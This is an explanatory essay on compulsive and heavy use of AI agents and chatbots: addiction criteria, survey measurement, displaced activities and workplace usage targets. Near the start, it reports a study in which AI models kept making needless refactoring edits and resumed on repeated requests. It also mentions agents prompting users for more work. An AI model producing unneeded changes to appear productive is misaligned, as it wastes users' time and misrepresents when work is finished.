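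Useful work also comes to an end, for example when a bug is fixed, but AI agents can make it harder to tell when that point has been reached. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested five AI models on 60 codebases by repeatedly asking them to refactor the code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. All five continued to edit when no further changes were needed, and even after stopping, they often started again if the user repeated the request. A user who keeps requesting improvements will therefore keep getting new results, and has to decide when the work is good enough.

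*Toxic Flow* compares running four agents to playing four slot machines, and exaggerates in claiming that something exciting is almost certain to happen in any minute. If each agent takes eight minutes and has a 20% chance of success, four agents produce at least one success in 59% of eight-minute rounds, and ten agents in 89%. Running more agents makes success more frequent but also more predictable, and so less like gambling. It also leaves more results waiting for a response, so users always have a reason to come back.

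### When another try is worth the time

A simple formula shows whether a worker should prompt again or do the task herself:

*Average gain from the next try = chance of success × time saved by a success − time per try*

Suppose each try takes 8 minutes and a success saves 60. With a 20% chance of success, the next try gains 4 minutes on average, and with a 10% chance it loses 2. The break-even point is about 13%. A worker who continues until she succeeds needs an average of five tries at 20%, or 40 minutes to save 60, and an average of ten tries at 10%, or 80 minutes for the same saving.

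The worker does not know her true chance of success when she starts, but she can learn from her failures. Suppose one of her last five tries at similar tasks succeeded, so she starts with an estimate of 20%. If she keeps failing, her record falls to one success in six tries, then one in seven, and so on.

| Failures on this task | Estimated chance of success | Average gain from the next try |
|---|---|---|
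| 0 | 20% | +4 minutes |
| 1 | 17% | +2 minutes |
| 2 | 14% | +0.6 minutes |
| 3 | 12.5% | −0.5 minutes |
| 5 | 10% | −2 minutes |

She should stop after three failures, when she has spent 24 minutes. She may go on because stopping feels like wasting those 24 minutes, although they are gone either way. She loses so little time on average with each further try that she may not notice, and if the eighth try succeeds, she will probably remember that persistence worked.

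A near success can also mislead her, because she may feel closest to succeeding when she should stop prompting. Suppose the third try produces a draft that she could fix by hand in 10 minutes. The draft has already saved her 50 of the 60 minutes, so another try can save at most 10 more. If each try takes 8 minutes, another is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%.

A worker who keeps prompting an AI tool because she wrongly expects the next try to save time is making an error of judgement, and people make such errors with all kinds of tools. Her use becomes compulsive if she knows that the next try will probably lose time, intends to stop, and prompts again anyway.

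When an agent works unattended, and starting it and checking the result take only 2 minutes of the worker's time, another try is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 3%. It can then be sensible to start an agent on an unlikely idea before bed, but a worker with many ideas will always have a good reason to start one more.

### What heavy users say about their own use

In 2026 several well-known programmers and writers described being unable to stop using their AI agents. Armin Ronacher, who created the web programming framework Flask, wrote in *Agent Psychosis* that he spent two months prompting Claude excessively and not sleeping. He built many tools that he hardly used, because building them had become easy but polishing them and putting them to use had not. He still considers agents a huge boost to productivity. But he thinks someone who is running a tenth parallel session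 at 3 a.m. and claims never to have been more productive may need a break, and he wonders how often that describes him.

The writer Alexandra Samuel gives a more detailed account in Thrive at Work's *Second thoughts on being raptured by Claude Code*. She ran four to ten sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. She usually goes to bed by 9:30, but began staying at her computer until 11:30 or midnight to start more overnight tasks. Sometimes she fell asleep as late as 2 a.m., and once she woke at 4:30 and was too curious about the results to go back to sleep. She also became frustrated with ordinary work because she could do only one thing at a time instead of ten.

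Samuel also felt uneasy when her agents were idle. At a restaurant, she wondered whether the other diners were worried about leaving their agents unattended. Others call this feeling "token anxiety", after the small units of text by which sellers measure AI use. Park's *Token anxiety and the hidden cost of control in the AI era* describes Silicon Valley parties where developers constantly monitor their agents instead of checking social media or share prices. In *Escaping the LLM Coding Rat Race*, a developer writes that he resolved to worry less about whether his agents were working. He had used them to ship good products but had neglected the slower work of finding customers, which keeping the agents busy did not speed up.

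Others are exhausted after productive days. Steve Yegge, who built a program for running many agents at once, wrote about this in his essay "The AI Vampire". He told the technology publisher O'Reilly that he now naps every day, sometimes twice. In his view, employers used to cause overwork by piling on tasks, but now Claude prompts programmers for more work and they agree because it is fun. The AI also solves the easy problems, leaving him only the hard ones.

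These people use AI far more than most. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a survey in which only a quarter of professional developers used agents at least weekly. That share has probably grown since, but even among regular users, few are likely to run ten sessions at once. Samuel spends more than 14 hours a day on her computer, phone and tablet. People who have intense experiences with AI are also more likely to write essays about their use than people who don't. Their wording may be exaggerated, too. Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, called himself "so addicted" to Claude Code after staying up until 5 a.m., in a post quoted by *Toxic Flow*, but he may have meant it partly as praise.

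Some of the reasons for long sessions have little to do with unpredictable rewards. LeadDev interviewed a security architect who had spent nearly three decades noticing flaws in other people's software and wishing he could build something better, which he now can. In *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026), Andrej Karpathy described himself as in a "state of psychosis" over what agents could do, and said he felt extremely nervous if he was not at the forefront. That sounds more like fear of falling behind than a craving for the next result.

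O'Reilly notes in an article on burnout that programmers worked through the night long before AI, and that those who use AI often find it just as hard to stop. But AI may have reduced the number of pauses. *Just one more prompt* argues that programmers used to have breaks while they waited for code to compile, tests to run or colleagues to review their work. People wait for agents too, but they can fill the wait by starting another agent. The essay's most extreme story, of someone who drove 76 minutes at night to fetch a laptop, is second-hand and anonymous.

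Samuel's account suggests that she kept considerable control. After a day of meetings and an evening with friends, she decided to leave her laptop closed and slept for ten hours. She then set fixed times for using Claude Code and turned off its notifications for long stretches. She had lost sleep and struggled to stop, but twelve hours of mostly doing other things were enough to interrupt the pattern.

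### What counts as an addiction

No official manual of psychiatric diagnoses includes AI addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* explains that the American manual, DSM-5-TR, recognises gambling disorder but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises both gambling disorder and gaming disorder.

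ICD-11 defines gaming disorder as a pattern in which a person loses control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues despite negative consequences. The pattern must cause marked distress or significant harm to family life, work or another important area, and must normally last at least 12 months. By analogy, a programmer might qualify if he repeatedly tried and failed to cut down on using AI tools for a year while his health and marriage suffered, but sleeping badly during two exciting months would not be enough.

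Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue that research on "ChatGPT addiction" has not met this standard. They found at least four questionnaires, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, which can make ordinary habits look like symptoms. An accountant who thinks about her spreadsheet program on the way to work, uses it more each year and is annoyed when it crashes would seem to show preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal. They want convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and impaired functioning before anyone calls heavy use an addiction. Otherwise, they warn, the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

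Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) are more concerned. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, they argue that features such as personalised responses and emotional validation can foster dependence, and they call for research into how support turns into dependence. The two positions are less opposed than their titles suggest, because a feature can plausibly encourage compulsive use even if nobody has yet shown that many people suffer from it. But emotional validation matters much more when someone discusses a break-up with a chatbot than when an agent rewrites a database query.

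### What AI-dependence questionnaires measure

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use that had appeared by July 2025. Twenty of them studied college or university students, and most surveyed people only once. Researchers often adapted their questions from scales for social media, smartphones or computers, and one study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

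Many of these scales combine different things in a single score. One included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which concerns control, alongside statements about ChatGPT being like an intimate friend and about always preferring it for finding information. A lonely teenager and a busy analyst could get the same total for different reasons. A scale that five other studies in the review adopted includes fear of becoming obsolete and concern about one's performance. Workers could give those answers because their jobs are insecure rather than because they feel compelled to use AI.

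Cut-offs can also mislead. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* classes scores as high if they fall in the top quarter of its sample, so about 25% of the sample scores "high" however many people in it are struggling. According to the paper, the scale is not a diagnostic tool and a high score does not indicate clinical addiction, but a headline could easily misreport the 25% as the share of researchers who are addicted.

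People also use the word "dependence" loosely. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults associated it with constant use, efficiency, delegation and losing abilities. But someone who uses a tool because it is efficient may still be able to stop. A study of young adults in Bogotá, cited in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, found that AI tools had more reinforcing value than money under some conditions. This doesn't necessarily show compulsion either, since people also give up money when they buy a tool they find useful.

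Few studies of compulsive AI use cover workers. One of the most relevant, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries, recruited mainly through the paid survey platform Prolific. Ten questions covered behaviours linked to addiction, such as spending longer with AI than intended, failing to cut down and becoming irritable without it. On most of these questions, more than half of respondents answered "often" or "very often".

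Their written answers gave a very different impression. When asked to imagine arriving at work without AI, 45 people said they would be slower or less efficient, and 35 said it would make little or no difference. One said they would switch to Google and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Only a few mentioned feelings, using words such as "annoying" or "draining". The researchers concluded that developers' use was habitual rather than compulsive.

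The written answers are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, because the question asked how losing AI would affect people's daily tasks. Someone who lies awake thinking about prompts could truthfully answer that they would use Google instead. But the ratings are hard to believe too, because a clear majority also said they often ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted AI to complete their work, which would be extraordinary for most of a profession. Some respondents may have read the questions loosely or tended to pick high answers. The researchers designed the survey to explore people's experiences and did not validate it as a measure of addiction, so it cannot show how many developers use AI compulsively.

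*The AI Coding Addiction Report* (Spektor, 2026), a survey of 305 developers conducted for the vendor Coddy Tech, is even weaker evidence. It found that Claude Code was the hardest coding tool to put down, but people can find something hard to put down without using it compulsively.

### Companion chatbots and evidence over time

Some of the clearest reports of addiction concern chatbots used for company, role play or emotional support. Neuroscience News describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or worried that they were. Researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Because they selected posts about addiction, the study can show what such experiences are like, but not how common they are or whether workplace tools such as spreadsheet assistants cause them.

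*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 American adults for a year. Problematic use was generally low at the end, averaging 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only seven people scored above the midpoint, and nobody averaged 4 or more. Scores correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44) or with using it for tasks and learning (0.37). This suggests that heavy use for work is less of a warning sign than turning to AI for comfort.

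The scale probably inflates the first of those correlations, because it includes using AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it to manage feelings. Suh and colleagues also dropped the question about unsuccessful attempts to cut down, one of the most useful for detecting compulsive use, because another questionnaire in the survey overlapped with it. The 35 people who did not return for the follow-up had been more impulsive on average and more likely to report a mental health condition, so the study may have missed some of those most at risk.

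All the participants had previously taken part in a 2024 experiment. Researchers assigned 89 people to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks to talk about matters such as stress and personal struggles, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. Dependence did not measurably increase in either group, and a year later Suh and colleagues found no clear difference in problematic use between the groups. However, the experiment did not involve work, and ten minutes a day is much less than running agents all evening.

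Tech.co's *Study Finds ChatGPT Is Addictive* describes a larger trial with more worrying results, in which the MIT Media Lab studied nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT over four weeks. Non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users, while personal conversations were associated with less dependence but more loneliness. This seems to contradict the idea that practical use is safe. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so people already inclined to depend on it may have become the heavy users.

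The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment showed that access to an AI tool at work does not alone make most people use it heavily, but this is weak evidence about agents. To find out whether agents cause compulsive use, researchers could give them to a random half of the developers who want them. Over several months, they could ask everyone in both groups each afternoon when they plan to stop working, and compare the answers with computer records of when they did.

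### What sellers gain from longer sessions

Whether a seller profits from long sessions depends on how it charges. Suppose an hour of agent use costs the seller $2 in computing. Each extra hour then reduces its profit by $2 on a plan that charges a flat $200 a month, but adds $1 on a plan that charges $3 an hour.

| Agent hours a month | Seller's profit on the flat plan | Seller's profit at $3 an hour |
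|---|---|---|
| 40 | $120 | $40 |
| 100 | $0 | $100 |
| 150 | −$100 | $150 |

Under a flat-rate plan, the seller wants customers to use the tool often enough to renew, but loses money on those who run agents all night. If the seller charges by use instead, every extra hour adds profit.

The user's incentives are the opposite. On a flat plan, another try costs her no extra money, so she only has to consider the time it takes. Unused allowance can even feel like waste. Karpathy said in his podcast interview that he felt nervous when he had subscription allowance left over. If she pays by use, each try has a visible price. Suppose she values her time at $1 a minute, and each try in the earlier example takes 8 minutes and costs $2. The break-even chance of success then rises from about 13% to 17%.

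That restraint largely disappears when an employer pays the bill, because the worker pays nothing for each additional prompt while the seller earns more from it. *Thoughts on Marginal Token Spend* (2026) says that a single engineer can now easily spend thousands of dollars a day on agents. In April, Orosz (2026) reported in *The Pulse* that Anthropic had stopped subsidising its plans for large companies and that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in three months. He expects companies to set a budget for each engineer, which would bring back some of the restraint, although company usage targets encourage more use.

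Some features of work tools may prolong sessions. Yegge mentions that Claude often asks whether there is anything else to do, and Samuel found she could not resist notifications asking her to move a task forward. Both features also have an ordinary use, because an agent that needs an answer has to ask for it. Companion apps go much further. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that Replika, Linky and Paradot assign levels to a user's "relationship" with a character. Replika also shows entries from the character's diary, some of which seem to encourage the user to disclose more.

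Sellers have also introduced limits. In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its subscriptions after some customers ran Claude Code around the clock. Anthropic's limits protect its computing capacity, but they can also force a user to stop. However, a limit that interrupts a task is a poor stopping point, because people find it hard to stop thinking about unfinished work. Tools could instead let users set their own finishing time, after which the agent would complete its current step and hold all notifications until morning. That would fit better with what Samuel ended up arranging for herself.

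## Which activities time with AI replaces

When Alexandra Samuel stayed up until midnight to start more agents, her extra time with AI came out of her sleep. A day has 24 hours, so every minute with an AI tool leaves one minute less for everything else. Critics once made this displacement argument about television. It doesn't identify which activities lose time, or account for the time AI can free up by shortening the activity it replaces.

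Suppose an analyst spends 90 minutes a day finding and reading information. She then starts using an AI tool for 15 minutes a day, with one of two results:

| Activity | Before AI | AI shortens her searches | AI cuts into her reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Reading | 30 minutes | 55 minutes | 15 minutes |
| AI tool | 0 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

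A log of her AI use shows 15 minutes either way, although her reading time nearly doubles in one case and halves in the other. The log reveals only what the other changes add up to:

*Minutes with AI + changes in all other activities = 0*

To find out which activities AI replaced, researchers need records of the time people spend on other activities as well as with AI. They also need to know how those activities would have changed without AI, since many were already growing or shrinking.

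### Questions to colleagues

Many workers now ask AI questions they used to ask coworkers. MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training, surveyed more than 22,000 employees in June and July 2026. According to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74% of regular AI users said they took such questions to a chatbot, 59% said they asked colleagues for second opinions less often, and 48% said they had fewer spontaneous conversations. MyIQ cautions that these answers do not establish that AI weakens relationships at work.

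The 74% could include people who redirect one question a month. People may also ask more questions once asking is easy. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One said they asked far more questions than before and took 80% to 90% of them to Claude. Someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now takes 80% of her questions to AI would ask colleagues four if her weekly total rose to 20, but still ten if it rose to 50. About half of the participants reported no change in how they worked with their team.

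In an experiment reported in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 248 knowledge workers read short descriptions of work situations, some with AI and some without, and rated how likely they would be to seek a colleague's help. AI lowered the average rating by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points. For looking up facts, which people were already less inclined to ask colleagues about, it was 0.12 points, small enough to be due to chance. So AI may replace some of the more valuable conversations, not just routine queries. But the overall drop was modest, and participants were predicting their behaviour in imaginary situations.

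Participants were 0.31 points more willing to seek help when colleagues could see their exchanges with the AI tool. Some explained that they would not have to describe the problem from scratch and could show they had already tried to solve it.

Mentoring could suffer if new employees ask their colleagues fewer questions. A new employee who asks why a client's report has an odd format may also learn that the client is difficult and whom to call about it, while her colleague finds out what she doesn't yet understand. In the MyIQ survey, 38% said newer workers had fewer natural chances to build relationships, a figure also reported in TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions*. However, a senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions but thought they were getting better answers and learning faster. These are impressions, and neither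 survey measured what new staff had learned.

Senior staff also gain time. If a manager gets six questions a day and spends five minutes answering each one and five more getting back into her own work, she loses an hour. If AI answers four of them, she regains 40 minutes, some of which she could spend on planned mentoring. Anthropic has introduced hackathons and lunches where engineers program in pairs, partly to keep people in contact, according to Fortune (2026).

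Other surveys show no loss of contact. *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?*, in Canadian HR Reporter, reports that 42% of 1,068 Australian employees surveyed in 2026 still went to a manager or colleague first. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) found no clear link between AI adoption in software teams and how often people coordinated. The heaviest AI users in a survey of 16,400 office workers by the design firm Gensler reported less time working alone and stronger team relationships, according to Meadowlands Media's *Survey*. This may be because people whose jobs involve more teamwork are quicker to adopt AI.

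### Public forums and web search

The steepest fall is in questions posted on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Users posted 17,938 in December 2024, 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land. The July figure is 99.3% below the peak of March 2014. That peak came more than eight years before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot explain the whole decline.

AI probably explains much of the recent decline in Stack Overflow activity. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a study that found a 25% fall in activity within six months of ChatGPT's release, with the largest drops in posts about the most widely used programming languages. Chatbots should answer questions about those languages best because they have the most training material on them.

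*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The decline in easier questions was concentrated in topics that people had already written about extensively. The researchers found no comparable shift in topics between 2019 and 2022, so the later change is less likely to be just a continuation of the old decline.

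The number of advanced questions fell even though their share grew about 3.6 times. A drop of more than 72% in the total number of questions would outweigh that growth, and the total fell by 82% between December 2024 and December 2025 alone. Programmers therefore seem to be taking many of their hard questions elsewhere too.

A smaller forum can also become less useful to those who stay. On a similar site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But the most experienced members had begun to leave earlier, and their share of accepted answers fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022.

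On Reddit, by contrast, people kept asking for practical advice after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give advice on subjects such as law or personal finance with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after the release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts did not appear to be offsetting a large decline in human-written ones. Early 2023 was too soon to see the full effect of AI. Posts had risen further by 2024 and 2025, but Google had by then changed how it used Reddit's content, which makes the later rise harder to interpret.

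Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis using 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. A fall after November 2022 is therefore weak evidence by itself that ChatGPT was the cause.

A 2025 study by Padilla and colleagues compared people's web searches before and after they started using chatbots. After adopting chatbots, people made fewer Google searches for information, but not fewer searches to reach a particular website. We would expect this pattern if people were using chatbots instead of Google to get answers.

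### Reading documents or relying on summaries

AI summaries can save reading time without replacing much thought. Suppose a lawyer receives five reports that each take an hour to read, and only one matters to her case. If she reads a three-minute summary of each and then the important report in full, she spends 75 minutes instead of five hours. If she relies on the summary for that report too, she saves another hour, but she may miss an exception in an appendix that she didn't know to ask about.

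Experiments suggest that AI summaries can lead to shallower knowledge even when they are accurate. In 2025 Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun published seven experiments in which a total of more than 10,000 people learned about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web links. Those who used the summary later wrote shorter and less original advice on the topic, even when both groups had seen the same core facts. The researchers attribute this to people who follow links having to find and combine the information themselves. The experiments covered everyday topics, so the results may not apply to specialists who already know the field.

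Evidence from workplaces is mostly anecdotal. One engineer told Anthropic that people who solve a hard problem themselves learn how the system works by reading documentation and code they don't end up using directly. The engineer said they read less of this material with Claude because it goes straight to the problem. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them in conversation, but now has to ask AI. Others said that trying out ideas faster had helped them learn. Neither Anthropic's survey nor its interviews measured how much anyone read.

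### What households did after adopting ChatGPT

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on life outside work. The study used browsing records from American home computers between 2021 and 2024. A language model sorted 160,000 websites by main purpose. Search engines, shops and education sites counted as productive, social media and sport as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. UCLA Anderson Review points out that this method counts every Google search as productive, even one for cat videos.

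Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in ways that also affect their browsing, so Blank and colleagues measured how much time each household spent in 2021 on sites whose functions ChatGPT could largely take over, such as Wikipedia. Households that spent more time on these sites were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. The researchers compared changes in browsing between 2022 and 2024 among 42,886 households, adjusting for age, income, region and the broad mix of sites they visited.

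A typical increase in this measure raised adoption by 2.5 percentage points and leisure browsing by about 4%, but did not change productive browsing. If the few additional adopters accounted for all of the extra leisure browsing, their own increase must have been very large. The ranges in the table are derived from the study's reported statistics.

| Browsing on home computers | Estimated change after adoption | 95% confidence interval |
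|---|---|---|
| All sites | 3.5 times as much | 1.3 to 9.5 times |
| Leisure sites | 4.5 times as much | 1.1 to 18.5 times |
| Productive sites, including ChatGPT | About the same | 0.4 to 3 times |

The direction of the estimated effect is more believable than its size. In 2021, productive sites took up about 55% of browsing time, mixed sites 27% and leisure sites at most 19%. For a household with that mix, the estimates for the separate categories imply about 60% more browsing in total, not 3.5 times as much. The method works with percentage changes, so a household that goes from five minutes of leisure browsing to 25 minutes counts as much as one that goes from five hours to 25 hours. The records also leave out phones. If exposed households were more likely to use ChatGPT on their phones, there were more adopters than the researchers counted, and the effect on each was smaller.

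Blank and colleagues conclude, without having observed it directly, that ChatGPT made online chores faster and that people spent the time saved on leisure. Productive time stayed about the same while total browsing rose, so the extra leisure on home computers must have replaced activities the records don't cover, such as watching television, using a phone or sleeping.

They infer the time savings in three steps:

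1. When rain keeps people indoors, they browse more. For every 1% increase in total browsing, productive browsing rises by 0.93% and leisure browsing by 1.37%.
2. Given how much adopters' leisure browsing grew, their productive browsing should have grown to about 2.8 times its earlier level.
3. It hardly changed. The researchers attribute the gap to ChatGPT, and estimate that it made productive tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

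This calculation assumes that adopters wanted to do more online chores and got them done in the same time. They may instead have moved some of their leisure from television to the computer, without wanting to do more chores. The study did not measure how many chores people completed, so its results fit either explanation.

Browsing around the time of ChatGPT use gives the researchers' account some support. In the half-hour windows when people used ChatGPT, 80% of their browsing was on productive sites. Adopting ChatGPT also reduced the share of browsing that went to search by 18 percentage points and to news by 4, and raised the share that went to games by 10.

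### Reading, thinking and relaxing in national time diaries

In 2025, Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 2.6 hours a day watching television, 21 minutes relaxing and thinking, and 16 minutes reading for pleasure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). People aged 25 to 34 spent 15 minutes relaxing and thinking, compared with 34 minutes among those aged 65 and over.

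The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) also found that time spent socialising fell from 41 to 35 minutes a day between 2015 and 2025, while games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37. ChatGPT existed for only the last three of those ten years. Reading began to decline even earlier. El-Naas (2025) reported in *Americans spend less time reading for fun and more time on screens* that reading for pleasure fell by 40% between 2003 and 2023.

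None of these changes can be attributed to AI. The published results have no category for AI use, and the 2025 survey covered only about 6,100 people and collected no diaries for six weeks in the autumn because of a government shutdown. The survey would also miss quite large effects. If one person in ten read for five minutes less a day because of AI, the national average would fall by 30 seconds, which is close to the 24 seconds a year by which reading was already declining (about 2.5% of 16 minutes).

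Jiang and colleagues did link AI exposure to less leisure away from screens, but they could not see who used AI.

### Replacing distraction or replacing thought

A worker who spends twenty minutes with an AI tool loses little if she would otherwise have scrolled through celebrity news, but she can lose more if she would have read a chapter of a book or taken a walk on which she might have solved a problem.

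There is little sign that time with AI replaces time spent on distractions. In the household study, leisure browsing and games grew after people adopted ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki studied six Reddit communities where people ask questions out of idle curiosity. After ChatGPT's release, posts there fell by 18% relative to hobby communities, but they had already been falling at almost exactly that rate for years.

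AI's effect on search and programming forums is much better documented than its effect on reading and reflection, largely because websites keep records and nobody logs the time people spend thinking. Browsing records also don't distinguish searches that are mostly distraction, such as clicking through ten pages of adverts to find a tax deadline, from those that require thought, such as comparing three conflicting accounts of a company's problems, which may be the most thoughtful part of an analyst's day.

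The closest evidence that AI use replaces idle reflection is that employees at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied sent prompts during lunch and before meetings. The American time-diary survey would probably miss this because it records only a person's main activity. Someone eating lunch would be recorded the same way whether they were also thinking about a problem or reading an agent's output.

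## Job insecurity, pay and competition between workers

Ranganathan and Ye observed employees who sent prompts during lunch although nobody had told them to. Some people do this because they enjoy it, but others may worry about looking slow next to colleagues who do it. Economists call the result a rat race, in which everyone works harder to get ahead of the others and so nobody gains a lead.

### Why workers may keep up a pace none of them wants

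Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, compete for one promotion. An AI tool saves each of them an hour a day. Each can hold back and use the hour for careful thought or a shorter day, or speed up and fill it with extra reports. The table shows how well off each ends up, with Ana's result first.

| | Ben holds back | Ben speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana speeds up** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

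If Ben holds back, Ana gets 4 by speeding up and 3 by holding back. If Ben speeds up, she gets 2 by speeding up and 1 by holding back. Whatever Ben does, Ana does better by speeding up, and the same is true for him. Both therefore speed up and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

These numbers follow from a few assumptions. The job itself is worth 1 to each analyst, the promotion is worth 4, and speeding up costs 1 in tiredness and lost time. The faster analyst gets the promotion, and each has an even chance if they are equally fast. Speeding up always raises an analyst's chance by 50 percentage points, so it pays whenever:

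*Value of the promotion ÷ 2 > cost of speeding up*

If AI makes extra reports easier to produce, speeding up becomes more tempting but less harmful. If the extra work reduces each analyst's payoff by 0.2 instead of 1, both end up with 2.8, slightly less than if they had held back. Competition does more harm when the extra reports still take up evenings or time for thought. Job insecurity intensifies the competition, because an analyst will sacrifice more to keep up if the slower of the two loses their job instead of just missing a promotion.

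In a larger group, some people give up. If ten analysts compete for the same promotion and nine speed up, the tenth would gain only a 10% chance of promotion by joining them. In this example the promotion is worth four times the effort of speeding up, so a 10% chance of it is worth only 0.4 times that effort. With these numbers, no more than four of the ten have a reason to speed up.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found evidence of a rat race at two large law firms. Partners in such firms share the income, so they want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who tend to work very hard. They cannot observe this tendency directly, so they rely on indicators such as the hours an associate has billed to clients. As a result, associates work inefficiently long hours.

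Unlike Ana and Ben, the associates differ in ways their employer cannot see. Suppose some are happy to work 50 hours a week and others only 40. If billing 50 hours were enough for promotion, the second group could do that for a few years, become partners and then slow down. The firm might therefore expect 60 hours, which only the first group will tolerate. They then work ten hours more than they would like, just to distinguish themselves from the second group.

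AI could make some of these indicators less useful. If anyone can produce a long report in an afternoon, counting reports no longer identifies the most diligent analyst, and an employer might respond by expecting even more reports. The law-firm study is three decades old, so it cannot show whether this is happening.

The model fails when employers don't rank workers against their colleagues. If everyone who meets a fixed standard gets promoted, Ben's extra reports don't harm Ana, and they help her if the two share a team bonus. Colleagues who work together for years may also avoid speeding up, because each can expect the others to follow, although this is harder when people use AI at home, where colleagues can't see them. Someone who enjoys building things with AI may not find the faster pace a burden.

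### How employers pushed AI use and then cut back

Some employers have made workers compete over how much they use AI. In early 2026 "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, became a sign of high performance in the technology industry. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Meta had an internal competition that rewarded token use. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia benefits from such spending because AI companies run their models on its chips. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Amazon ranked employees by token use on a leaderboard and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews.

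Other employers set higher quotas for output. The software company studied by He and colleagues, for example, aimed to double accepted pull requests per engineer. An output quota at least requires work that somebody has accepted, whereas a worker can climb a leaderboard of token use by running agents on tasks that nobody needs.

The spending soon became hard to justify. Landymore describes one employee who used more than $150,000 worth of tokens in a month, and cites research that found the most AI-intensive businesses were spending around $7,500 per employee a month. A senior Uber executive said AI was not producing clear productivity gains to match its cost. Vincent Gusdorf, who leads AI analysis at the credit rating company Moody's, told O'Brien that it is "very easy to create something you don't need with AI".

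By June 2026 Amazon and Meta had dropped their leaderboards, and Uber had capped token spending at $1,500 per employee a month. Uber's cap comes to $18,000 a year, about 7% of the amount Huang had recommended for an engineer paid $500,000. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T also introduced limits.

These companies cut back because of the bills, and they may still expect as much from their staff. An engineer whose quota stays the same while her token allowance shrinks may have to work harder. The reports rely mostly on spending figures and executives' opinions, so they show that some companies were disappointed but not how much useful work the tokens produced.

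### What happened when a company required 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on usage targets, from a large medical-device company in China. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office and sales staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. The penalty was a warning for a first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

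The requirement got people to try the tool. Another 31.2% of employees used it for the first time in April, and 9.1% in May. But many did just enough to comply. Among those who used it, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use surged towards the end of each month. The researchers could read every query, and classed 31% as exact repeats or unrelated to work.

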